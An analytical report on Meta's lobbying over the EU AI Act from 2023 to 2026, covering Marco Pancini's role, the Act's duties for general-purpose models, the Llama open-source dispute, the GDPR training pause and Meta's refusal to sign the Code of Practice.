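# Marco Pancini and Meta's case on the EU AI Act, 2023 to 2026

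## Pancini's role at Meta and what the AI Act requires

Marco Pancini has represented Meta, the American owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, before EU institutions as its Head of EU Affairs. Meta developed Llama, a family of large language models whose trained parameters anyone can download, which gave it a direct stake in the AI Act. The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence and sets duties for AI systems and models according to risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it in 2024 and amended it in July 2026, a few weeks before most of it was due to apply.

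Meta pressed EU policymakers for lighter rules on open models, and later argued that legal uncertainty and compliance costs were holding back AI in Europe. Pancini made part of that case in public, but others at Meta made more of it than he did.

### Who speaks for Meta

Few public records document Pancini's role. LobbyFacts' *Meta Platforms Ireland Limited and its various subsidiaries*, a profile built on the EU's lobbying register, lists a European Parliament access pass for Cesare Marco Pancini, as a Meta lobbyist, from 29 September 2023. In February 2024 he signed a company post, *How Meta Is Preparing for the EU’s 2024 Parliament Elections*, as Head of EU Affairs. The post is about election integrity and does not mention the AI Act. He had the same title in December 2025, when he spoke on a Brussels panel about simplifying the EU's digital laws. Whether he still holds the role in late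 2026 is unconfirmed.

The job of Head of EU Affairs is better documented for an earlier holder, Aura Salla, who is now a member of the European Parliament. *Aura Salla*, a speaker profile from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, describes the job as overseeing the company's engagement on EU policy with the European institutions and the member states. *Call to withdraw European Parliament's Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*, a letter published by the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, objects to Salla's appointment as rapporteur on a file about EU data rules. It calls her former job an "executive lobbying position" and dates her time in it from May 2020 to April 2023.

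Pancini's post is a senior one in a large lobbying operation. Meta declared EU lobbying costs of €9 million to €10 million for 2023 and 41 lobbyists, many of them part-time, equivalent to about 18 full-time posts. Meta lists the AI Act first among the files it targets. By May 2024, LobbyFacts had counted 222 meetings since late 2014 between Meta and commissioners, their advisers or the Commission's directors-general. Two of these, on 30 November and 1 December 2023, concerned AI and took place about a week before negotiators reached a deal on the Act. The entries name the Commission officials who attended but not Meta's representatives, so they do not show whether Pancini attended.

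Ania Helseth, Meta's policy manager in Brussels for AI, media and intellectual property, described how the company decides what to tell lawmakers on *HL Influencers*, a podcast from the law firm Hogan Lovells. She said the Brussels team works with colleagues in the United States, Australia, Singapore and elsewhere, and meets with them to agree on a common position. By her account, a Meta policy officer who speaks in public is presenting a position agreed internally. Pancini may well believe what he says, but his statements are evidence of the company's position and only weak evidence of his own views.

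The main source for his views on the AI Act requires the same caution. Meta's *Tech leaders urge Brussels to shift from compliance to competitiveness* (2025), which reports the December panel, ran as partner content on the website of the broadcaster Euronews. Meta paid for the article, chose the topics and had final approval, and Euronews journalists had no part in it. The article is therefore good evidence of what Meta wanted Brussels to hear, but not of how the other speakers or the audience received that message.

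Two senior colleagues besides Helseth appear in this account, Joel Kaplan and Markus Reinisch. Kaplan, the Chief Global Affairs Officer, is responsible for policy worldwide. He joined in 2011 after serving as deputy chief of staff for policy in George W. Bush's White House, according to Meta's *Joel Kaplan*. Hetzner (2025), in *Zuckerberg’s new policy chief warns EU Meta will run to Trump*, called him the company's top lobbyist and reported his warning that Meta would turn to Donald Trump if it felt Brussels was treating it unfairly. Reinisch, Vice President of Public Policy for Europe, came from the telecoms company Vodafone in 2018 and manages Meta's policy strategy for the region, according to 5G Italy's *Markus Reinisch*. He gave the opening remarks at Meta's Brussels symposium on AI in March 2026, which the company published as *Can Europe Seize the AI Moment?* (2026). Kaplan's threats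 and Reinisch's speeches are part of Meta's case, but they are not Pancini's statements, even where he would presumably agree.

### How the Act sorts AI

The Act mostly regulates how AI is used, so the same technique can have almost no duties attached in one product and be heavily regulated in another. The law firm HSF Kramer outlines the categories.

The Act's top risk category covers uses that it bans outright, such as social scoring, manipulating people's behaviour, and inferring the emotions of employees or pupils. The 2026 amendment extends the ban from 2 December 2026 to systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

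Most of the Act's detail concerns the next category, high-risk systems. These include AI for critical infrastructure, for certain decisions in education, and for hiring and managing workers, as well as AI used as a safety component in products that already need an outside safety check. A provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) must control the quality of its data, keep documentation and records, design for human oversight, meet standards of accuracy and security, and show through a conformity assessment that it has done all this. Deployers, the organisations that use the system in their own work, have fewer duties.

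A lighter set of rules covers transparency. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with a chatbot, and providers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video as artificial. The scholarly introduction *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains that deployers who use emotion recognition, where it is legal, must inform the people exposed to it. The Act places no specific duties on other AI software, which makes up the majority.

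A large language model is hard to place in this scheme because the same model can draft an email or rank job applicants. The Commission's first draft had no rules for such models. Lawmakers added a separate chapter on "general-purpose AI models" during the negotiations, as generative AI spread. Helseth has complained that they added it almost at the last moment, without enough thought about its consequences. It is the most important chapter for Meta, which develops Llama.

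### Two tiers of duties for general-purpose models

The AI Act applies to anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market, "whether for payment or free of charge", according to the definition reproduced in Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. The European Commission has confirmed that the rules bind providers wherever they are established, so they also cover a developer based in California.

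Every provider starts with four duties under the European Commission's *Article 53*. First, it must keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give this to the authorities on request. Second, it must give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own obligations under the Act.

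The third duty is to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The 2019 copyright directive allows the copying of lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has opted out by reserving the right. Above all, the provider needs a way to detect and respect these opt-outs. Finally, the provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, using a template from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models.

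Open models get a partial exemption. Article 53(2) lifts the two documentation duties if the provider releases the model under a free and open-source licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution, and publishes its parameters, including the weights, and information on its architecture and usage. Article 54 also exempts open models from the requirement that a provider outside the EU appoint a representative inside it.

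Developers of open models must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary, though some press accounts have wrongly said that the copyright duty doesn't apply to them. Recital 104, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, explains that lawmakers kept both duties because publishing a model's weights does not necessarily reveal what data went into it, or whether the developer respected copyright in collecting that data. The open-source exemption is therefore narrower than its name suggests. It mostly relieves developers of writing documentation for regulators and customers, who can already download and inspect the model.

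It also disappears for the upper tier of models, those with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and that can spread at scale through the products built on them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives this definition and the extra duties. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*), in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

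The line between the tiers depends on computing power. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a floating-point operation being one elementary calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, shows how this works. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token:

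6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta's own technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the same figure, which is almost four times the Act's threshold. The 70-billion-parameter version, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, falls below the threshold at about 6 × 10^24 operations.

The exemption therefore does not cover the larger model, however open its licence, unless Meta can rebut the presumption. It would cover the smaller model if Llama's licence counts as free and open-source under the Act, but critics dispute that it does.

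The Act uses a training compute threshold as a stand-in for capability, but the recital in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* acknowledges that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after release. The Act therefore allows for correction in both directions. A provider whose model crosses the threshold has to notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on evaluations of its capabilities, its number of users or its access to tools.

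Providers in both tiers can demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice until formal technical standards exist. A provider that chooses not to follow a code has the same duties and must show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies.

### Timetable and fines

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its provisions apply from different dates. The dates below come from the original text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*.

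| Date set in 2024 | What was to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited uses; duty to ensure that staff understand the AI they work with |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; most of the rules on fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including those on stand-alone high-risk systems and transparency; fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that already need third-party safety checks |

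The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law, later moved the two high-risk dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

Model providers thus had a year in which the duties bound them but the Commission could not yet enforce them. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* presents this gap as part of the Act's design. Stieffatre's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reports that models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Llama 3.1 405B is one of these models. When Meta's representatives spoke in 2024 and 2025 of the Act's burden on model developers, the rules they described either did not yet apply or could not yet lead to fines.

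Article 99 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for companies that engage in banned practices. The maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1 per cent for giving the authorities false or misleading information. Article 101 makes the Commission responsible for fining providers of general-purpose models, also up to €15 million or 3 per cent. Three per cent of Meta's 2024 revenue of about $164.5 billion is roughly $4.9 billion.

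## 2023 to March 2024: Meta's case for lighter rules on open models

Meta made its most detailed case on the AI Act in the second half of 2023, while Parliament, the Council and the Commission were negotiating the final text in closed talks called a trilogue. The company wanted lawmakers to regulate how people use AI models rather than the models themselves, and to apply the lightest rules to models that anyone can download. It won some of the concessions it sought on open models but none on copyright. Pancini spoke for the company in March 2024, when Parliament approved the Act.

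### The dispute over foundation models

The trilogue dispute was about whether the company that develops a model like the one behind ChatGPT should be responsible for it, or the companies that build products on it. In their December 2022 position, the member states put duties on general-purpose AI only where it might be used for a high-risk purpose, and left the details for later. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the December 2023 deal, a developer could have avoided those duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms.

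Parliament went much further in June 2023. Its Article 28b covered every "foundation model", whatever its eventual use. The term meant a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Developers would have had to involve independent experts, and to find and reduce foreseeable harm from their models to people's health, safety and rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have had to disclose that the output came from AI, design the models not to produce illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted training data.

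By late October the two sides seemed close to a compromise that kept the strictest duties for the most powerful models. It failed on 9 November, when Germany, France and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models at a Council working group meeting. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early, according to Taylor Wessing. The three governments then proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in a joint paper, which Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* summarises. They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI and not in the technology.

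France and Germany each had a national company to protect, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Both companies feared that strict rules would leave them further behind their American and Chinese competitors. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was advising Mistral, wrote that Parliament's provisions would in effect prohibit European large language models. Meta benefited from this resistance even though it was one of the American companies the Europeans were trying to catch.

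On 19 November the Commission proposed a compromise that replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and kept two tiers, with basic documentation from all developers and much of the detail left to codes of practice. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December that followed this structure, with binding duties for every developer.

### What Meta asked for and what it got

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, published the position paper that Meta wrote in September 2023. It also described a 134-page document that Meta had sent to member states. The document was a table in the format the negotiators were using, with columns for the positions of the Commission, Parliament and the Council. Meta replaced their column for the draft agreement with one headed "Meta's suggestion", which gave new wording for dozens of articles and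 sub-articles and reasons for each change.

Few organisations could afford to do this. The Observatory also counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, 84 of them with companies and trade associations. Google and Microsoft, however, met members of Parliament more often than Meta did.

Meta's opening principle, that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, was widely shared in the industry. In *AI Act* (2023), a statement from CCIA Europe, a trade association to which Meta belongs, 15 industry groups asked negotiators to regulate only high-risk applications of foundation models. Google made the same point, comparing the planned tier for advanced models to regulating the details of how a car is produced instead of crash-testing it.

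The principle makes sense for a model with one narrow purpose, which is what the Commission had in mind in 2021 when it assumed that a company building a high-risk system could get the information it needed from its suppliers. It makes less sense for a large language model. A company that builds a recruitment tool on Llama did not choose the training data and can't work out from the weights what it contained. If the model is biased against some applicants, Meta is better placed to find the cause.

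Lawmakers rejected the principle but applied their own much less widely than Parliament had proposed. Only developers of models in the systemic-risk tier have to assess and mitigate risks. The negotiators had considered thresholds for that tier from 10^21 to 10^26 floating-point operations, and chose 10^25, close to the lenient end. This mattered to Meta. Its largest open model at the time, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, had trained on about 2 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb comes to:

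6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 8.4 × 10^23

Llama 2's training compute was about a twelfth of the threshold. If negotiators had chosen 10^23, the upper tier would have included Llama 2 from the start. Under the threshold they chose, Meta had no open model in that tier until it released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024.

Meta wanted Article 28b to apply only to closed models, and a new Article 28c to set lighter duties for open ones. It got something like the second request. The final law's exemption for open models covers only documentation. In the upper tier, the law treats open and closed models alike, as the *Position Paper* from RCG, a group that works on global catastrophic risks, had asked in October 2023.

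The exemption is weak evidence of Meta's influence, because others had asked for special treatment of open models earlier. The European Parliament's May 2023 press release, *AI Act*, shows that the committee text already exempted AI components under open-source licences. Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future asked lawmakers to adapt Article 28b to open-source development in *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. Most of them had a better claim than Meta to speak for small developers.

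In *The AI Act and Foundation Models*, Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, asked for relief for small, community-run projects and stated that it was not seeking an exemption for its own commercial work. Meta's proposal, by contrast, depended on whether a model was open and would have covered Meta itself, one of the world's largest companies.

Meta told member states that the AI Act was "not the right place to regulate copyright". There was a reasonable argument for this, since the EU's 2019 copyright directive already governed text and data mining. But rights holders can hardly enforce an opt-out from such mining if they don't know what a developer has copied. As Corporate Europe Observatory pointed out, Meta also had an obvious interest in the outcome because it was facing copyright lawsuits.

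Meta lost completely on copyright, since the copyright duties bind developers of both open and closed models. In one respect the final rules are broader than Parliament's version, because they require a summary of all training content rather than only copyrighted training data.

Meta argued that the AI Act should not duplicate other EU laws. One of its examples was AI intended to influence elections, which Parliament wanted to classify as high-risk. Meta said other EU rules already covered this. Lawmakers kept the category anyway. The European Commission's *Recital 62* shows that they knew of the overlap, because the text applies "without prejudice to" the EU's separate regulation on political advertising. The text excludes tools that campaigns use only for internal organisation.

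The outcome was better for Meta on recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see in their feeds. Parliament had put the largest social media platforms' recommender systems on the high-risk list, but the final law left them out. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already requires Facebook and Instagram to assess the risks of these systems, so there was a real case against a second set of rules. The omission was probably worth more to Meta's existing business than the exemption for open models.

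### Pancini's statement of March 2024

Parliament approved the negotiated text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. In Reuters' *Europe one step away from landmark AI rules after lawmakers’ vote*, Pancini said it was critical not to lose sight of AI's potential to foster European innovation and enable competition, and added that "openness is key here". Reuters also reported, in its own words, that Meta had warned against measures that could stifle innovation.

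In his sentence, Pancini discussed only the benefits of open AI, and neither welcomed the Act nor criticised any part of it. This was a sensible subject, because Parliament had just approved an exemption for "free and open-source" models and the Commission would have to decide which models qualified. Amazon's spokesperson welcomed the vote, while the director general of the lobby group BusinessEurope complained that companies could not be certain what the law meant because it would need so much secondary legislation and guidance.

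In the quotation, Pancini gave no evidence for his claim about competition and innovation. Meta had made the argument at greater length a few weeks earlier, in two memos to Italy's Chamber of Deputies. In one, Meta (2024) argued that open models spread access to a technology that a few companies would otherwise control. The other (Meta, 2024) is about lower costs for businesses and cites a report that the consultancy Oxera produced for Meta. The memos show the company's position at the time, but they are not Pancini's words.

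### The case for and against lighter rules

The economic argument for open models is sound within limits. A company that downloads a model's weights can run it on its own machines, adapt it with its own data, and keep that data away from the developer. It pays for computing but not for each query, and the developer cannot raise the price or withdraw the version it already has. This helps small European firms that could never afford to train a large model. Open models also put pressure on the prices of companies that sell access to closed ones. The size of these effects is much less certain, and a report made for Meta is not the best source on this. The Economist's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta’s beef with the open-source AI community* reports more than 300 million downloads of Llama models since early 2023, but downloads are weak evidence that anyone built a useful product.

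Open weights also help outsiders find faults. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that releasing Llama 2 would let an "army of experts" track how people used it, according to GPB's *Meta president of global affairs Nick Clegg expresses confidence*. Researchers who download the weights can run tests that a closed developer might never allow. But they can't see the training data unless the developer publishes it, so open weights are a poor substitute for the training summary that Meta was trying to keep out of the Act.

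The main objection is that a developer can't take released weights back. If a closed model turns out to help with fraud or cyberattacks, its developer can change it, block the users responsible or shut it down. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version, but copies of the old one stay in circulation, and anyone with modest skills can train away its safeguards. Meta itself acted on this concern in June 2023, when it dropped a plan to release Voicebox, a model that reproduces human voices, because it feared that people would use it to deceive. It still released Llama 2 the next month.

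That decision suggests a better rule than the one Meta proposed. Whether release is safe depends on what the model can do. Release is permanent, which is a reason to test a dangerous model more beforehand. Making a small developer document a weaker model achieves little, because users could learn most of the same information by inspecting the model. The final law roughly follows this logic, although it uses training compute as a crude measure of capability. Open Future, an organisation that advocates open AI, argues in *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* that a lack of regulation would not benefit open-source AI either. The arguments for openness support the exemption lawmakers adopted for smaller models, but not the wider one Meta wanted.

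### Is Llama open source?

The exemption also depends on the licence. Under Recital 102, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, a free and open-source licence lets people run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve the software and data, though it can set conditions such as crediting the original developer. Willison finds it credible that Meta calls Llama "open source" partly because of the Act's exemptions.

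Since Llama 2, Llama's licence has required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission. Fortune (2023) reported that the Llama 2 licence also banned using the model to improve other language models. Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told the magazine that Llama 2 was not fully open source but was far more open than other recent releases of comparable models.

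In 2025 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission not to treat such models as open source under the Act. In a letter published by the Open Source Initiative (2025), which maintains a widely used definition of open source, they described this kind of AI as "only free and open until a business wants to compete with them". They also objected that the companies withhold code and information about training data.

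The letter is right about the principle but overstates two details. Meta had relaxed the training ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and now lets developers use the model's output to improve other models if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. The 700 million limit applies only to companies that had already passed it when Meta released the version in question, so it affects a handful of Meta's rivals, not every start-up that becomes successful. Llama 3.2 brought a more serious restriction for Europeans in September 2024. Under its usage policy, individuals and companies based in the EU get no licence for its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, though they may use products that others build with them. Meta kept the restriction for Llama 4 in 2025. The restriction is hard to reconcile with the claim that Llama's openness serves European innovation.

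In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission confirmed that open-source models are exempt from some duties "under certain circumstances" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Under the guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it restricts use above a certain number of users or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Llama's 700 million-user limit looks like a clear case of the first restriction. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently, but Meta would be unwise to count on the exemption.

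Whether Meta's models count as open source makes only a limited practical difference to the company. Llama 3.1 405B can't use the exemption in any case, and for smaller models Meta would mainly have to produce documentation, which a company of its size can easily do. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) describes the definition of open source as still unsettled, and recommends that the EU make the Open Source Initiative's version a minimum condition for funding.

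### Meta's move towards closed models

Meta's commitment to openness has weakened since Pancini's statement. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source as AI approached superintelligence. In April 2026, Meta introduced Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs. Tech Jacks Solutions, a blog relaying another outlet's report, describes a "hybrid" strategy in which Meta's most advanced systems stay proprietary while others remain open. It is unclear from this second-hand account which systems Meta will keep proprietary.

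If the report is right, the change weakens Meta's standing to ask for lighter rules on the grounds of openness. A European firm that built its product on Llama has no assurance that Meta's next leading model will be available on the same terms, and the exemption Meta sought in 2023 would not apply to a model it keeps closed. The change does not refute the case for open models, which never depended on Meta's sincerity. Companies can still use the Llama versions they have downloaded, and other developers publish weights too. The change also does not strictly contradict what Meta said earlier, since the company told Italian lawmakers in February 2024 that closed models were valid as well.

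## September 2024 to July 2025: the open letter and the refusal to sign the Code of Practice

After the AI Act became law, Meta's public argument in Europe focused less on the benefits of open models and more on the harm caused by uncertainty about what the rules allow. The company first made this argument about personal data, in an open letter of September 2024 that Mark Zuckerberg signed. It then applied the argument to the Code of Practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, when Joel Kaplan announced that Meta would not sign the Code. Pancini did not sign the letter, and there is no known public statement by him on the letter or the Code.

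### The letter of September 2024

*Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI* appeared on 19 September 2024 with 49 signatures. Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, signed for Meta. The other signatories included the heads of Ericsson, SAP, Spotify and Thyssenkrupp, as well as several academics and start-up founders.

The letter presents its signatories as a broad European group, but Meta largely drove the initiative, according to heise online's *Open letter*. Tremolada reports in *'EU changes course on Ai and data'* that Zuckerberg paid to publish the letter in major newspapers. None of Meta's big American AI rivals signed it. Neither did Mistral or Aleph Alpha, the two European developers that France and Germany had tried to protect in 2023.

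The letter warns that inconsistent regulation will make the EU miss out on open models and multimodal models, both of which Meta was developing. It says that the most capable open models could add hundreds of billions of euros to the European economy, but gives no source for the figure.

The open letter names only one law, the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, and never mentions the AI Act. The only authorities it criticises by name are the data protection authorities, for creating "huge uncertainty" about which data developers can use for training. It asks for "harmonised, consistent, quick and clear decisions" that let developers train AI on European data.

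That request combines a demand for consistency with a demand for a particular answer. If every authority in Europe had ruled that Meta needed its users' consent, the law would have been clear, but the letter's signatories would hardly have been satisfied. The Commission's response was mild. According to OODA Loop, it said it was stepping up its support for AI innovation and that the next justice commissioner would have to make sure data protection law met commercial as well as law enforcement needs.

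### The dispute over users' posts

The letter followed a dispute over Meta's training data, which *AI at Risk in the EU* (Arnal, 2025) describes in detail. In May 2024 Meta told its European users that it would train Llama on their Facebook and Instagram posts dating back to 2007, but not on their private chats. The GDPR allows a company to use personal data only on certain legal grounds. Meta relied on "legitimate interest", which lets a company use data without asking first if its reasons outweigh the effect on people's rights. Users could opt out. The main alternative was consent, which would have limited Meta to the posts of users who opted in.

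On 6 June the privacy group noyb, led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, complained to 11 national authorities. It argued that Meta had no legitimate interest in such broad use of the data and was putting the burden on users. On 14 June Meta paused the plan at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission, which is its lead regulator because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin.

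Meta also held back products. In August Zuckerberg and Spotify's Daniel Ek said that regulatory uncertainty would prevent Meta from releasing its upcoming multimodal Llama model in Europe, DIGIT reported. The Llama 3.2 licence put this into effect the next month. In the United Kingdom, which kept an almost identical version of the GDPR after Brexit, Meta announced on 13 September that it would go ahead with training. It had given British users a simpler way to object and more time to do so.

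The Irish regulator meanwhile asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, for an opinion. The Board published it on 17 December 2024. It accepted that legitimate interest could justify training an AI model and set out a three-step test. A company must identify a legitimate interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and show that people's rights do not outweigh it. The third step depends partly on whether people could reasonably have expected this use of their data. The Board left national authorities to apply the test to each case.

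Meta AI, the company's chatbot, reached the EU in spring 2025, about a year and a half after its American launch. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would resume training on Europeans' public posts. A court in Cologne refused a German consumer organisation's request to stop the training, which started a few days later, on 27 May, with Meta still relying on legitimate interest and an opt-out. The pause had lasted almost a year in the EU and three months in the UK.

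### Was the uncertainty real?

Even Schrems, Meta's main opponent, accepted part of the complaint, though he did not accept that Meta's training was lawful. He told Meyer (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Europe needs more consistent AI regulation*, that the company was "absolutely right" about the authorities' conflicting views, and that some of their guidelines showed no understanding of how large language models work.

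Arnal argues that the problem is how the EU implements the GDPR, not the regulation itself. She counts up to 46 authorities that could each interpret the GDPR differently: one in each of the 27 member states, 16 in the German states, and one each in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The Irish regulator leads on Meta, but other authorities had often challenged its decisions, and the Board can overrule it in such disputes. The Irish regulator therefore had good reason to consult the Board before letting Meta proceed, and the consultation took months.

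Her comparison with the UK is useful because the law there is so similar, but she overstates it. She writes that the British authorities approved Meta's plan, although she also reports that the regulator did not approve it. The regulator let Meta proceed at its own risk and continued to monitor it. Still, Meta had to wait nearly four times as long in the EU under similar law, which supports her main point.

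The Board's opinion did not settle much. *The EDPB’s AI Opinion Shows the Need for GDPR Enforcement Reform* criticizes the opinion for listing many things a developer can try, without any guarantee that every authority will find them sufficient. Arnal would give the Board more power to make binding decisions. This would make the law more predictable, but perhaps not in the way Meta hoped. She says that most of the largest Irish fines resulted from such decisions, and that most of the largest fines were against Meta.

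The letter did little to support this argument. In GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws*, Scott Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, said the signatories complained of inconsistency without elaborating on it, and the letter indeed identifies no conflicting decisions. Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group gave an example in the same article. He said the GDPR is unclear on web scraping, so authorities in countries such as France and the Netherlands had reached slightly different conclusions about it.

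The European consumer organisation BEUC rejected the idea that Europeans were missing out. Its spokesman Sébastien Pant told Kroet, in *No downside for EU consumers from blocking tech giants' AI tools*, that companies must make sure their products comply with the law before launching them, and that the law should not bend to fit new features. This is right in principle, but it assumes a company can find out what the law requires, and in the second half of 2024 Meta could not get a reliable answer on legitimate interest. Euroconsumers, another consumer group, asked the authorities for clearer guidance in the same article.

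Meta could, however, have asked users for consent, although it would probably have got much less data. It could also have offered its products without training them on Europeans' posts. X stopped using Europeans' personal data for training and LinkedIn never started, and both still offered their AI features in Europe. Meta's position that a model without European idioms, knowledge and culture was not worth deploying there was a commercial judgement. Legal uncertainty is therefore a good explanation for the pause in training, but it only partly explains the missing products.

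The episode is a reason to reform GDPR enforcement, but it is hardly evidence against the AI Act, because the Act's duties for model providers did not apply until August 2025.

### What the Code of Practice does

The Act sets out the duties of model providers in general terms, and the Code of Practice explains how to meet them. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to write it, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. According to the European Commission, the process drew more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rights holders and governments, and over 1,600 written submissions. The final version came out on 10 July 2025.

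The Code of Practice has three chapters. The transparency chapter provides a form for the documentation that Article 53 of the Act requires. The copyright chapter turns the duty to have a copyright policy into specific practices. These include keeping pirated material out of training and respecting creators' requests to leave their work out, according to ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*.

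The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks these companies to write a framework that explains how they will manage such risks and what level they consider acceptable. Before releasing a model, a company must identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards and assess the risks again.

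Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission mainly checks whether signatories follow the Code, and it promised not to penalise them in the first year for commitments they had not yet fully implemented. Companies that do not sign have to prove compliance in some other way. The Commission's *General FAQ* suggests they do a "gap analysis" that compares their own measures with those in the Code, and warns them to expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

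### From "unworkable" to a refusal

At a Meta event in Brussels on 4 February 2025, five months before the Code was finished, Kaplan said that it added rules that went beyond the AI Act in ways that were "frankly, unworkable", and that Meta would not sign the draft as it stood. Kroet reported the remarks in *Meta top official warns penalising US companies will not make EU competitive*. Kaplan also complained of "unnecessary hurdles" for Western open-source models, according to Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”*.

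Ania Helseth, the Meta policy manager in Brussels, gave a fuller account in her interview with Hogan Lovells, before the final text of the Code came out. She said Meta had no position yet because it was waiting for that text. She found the drafting process difficult because there were so many participants that AI companies struggled to be heard, although only they would have to comply. They also had to plan their next models without knowing what the Code would require. She wanted the EU to pause implementation of the Act before discussing whether the answer was regulation, self-regulation or something in between.

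Her complaint about the number of participants is weak. Authors whose work ends up in training data have an interest in the copyright chapter, and companies that build on a model need to know what its developer will tell them. Her complaint about timing is stronger. The experts were supposed to finish by April 2025, but the final Code appeared 23 days before the duties began to apply. The delay was less serious because the Commission could not fine model providers for another year, but that did not help a company decide how to train its next model.

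Kaplan announced the refusal on LinkedIn on 18 July, writing that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". According to Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, he objected that the Code left model developers unsure of their legal position and contained measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The Commission published its guidelines for model providers the same day, so he is unlikely to have taken them into account in his statement.

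Kaplan also cited a letter from earlier that month in which 44 large European businesses, including Airbus, BNP, Bosch and Siemens, urged the Commission to "Stop the Clock" on the Act, according to TipRanks. He said Meta shared their concern that overreach would hold back advanced AI in Europe. The letter shows that discontent with the Act went well beyond American technology companies, but it is weaker support for refusing to sign the Code. Mistral signed the Code even though, as The Decoder reported, it was among the European companies that had asked for a two-year delay, which the Commission declined at the time.

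### Kaplan's first ground: legal uncertainty

The announcement did not specify which provisions were uncertain. Meta gave examples three months later, in its submission to the Commission on simplifying the EU's digital laws. Meta (2025) objected that researchers had not agreed on standards for evaluating advanced models. It also said the Act requires "up-to-date" documentation without specifying how big a change calls for an update, and adequate cybersecurity without defining a technical baseline.

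Meta also objected to Recital 106, under which developers should comply with EU copyright law wherever they train their models. Meta argued that copyright is territorial, so the law of the place where the copying happens should apply. This is a serious legal point, and a developer that trained its model lawfully in the United States has reason to want it settled.

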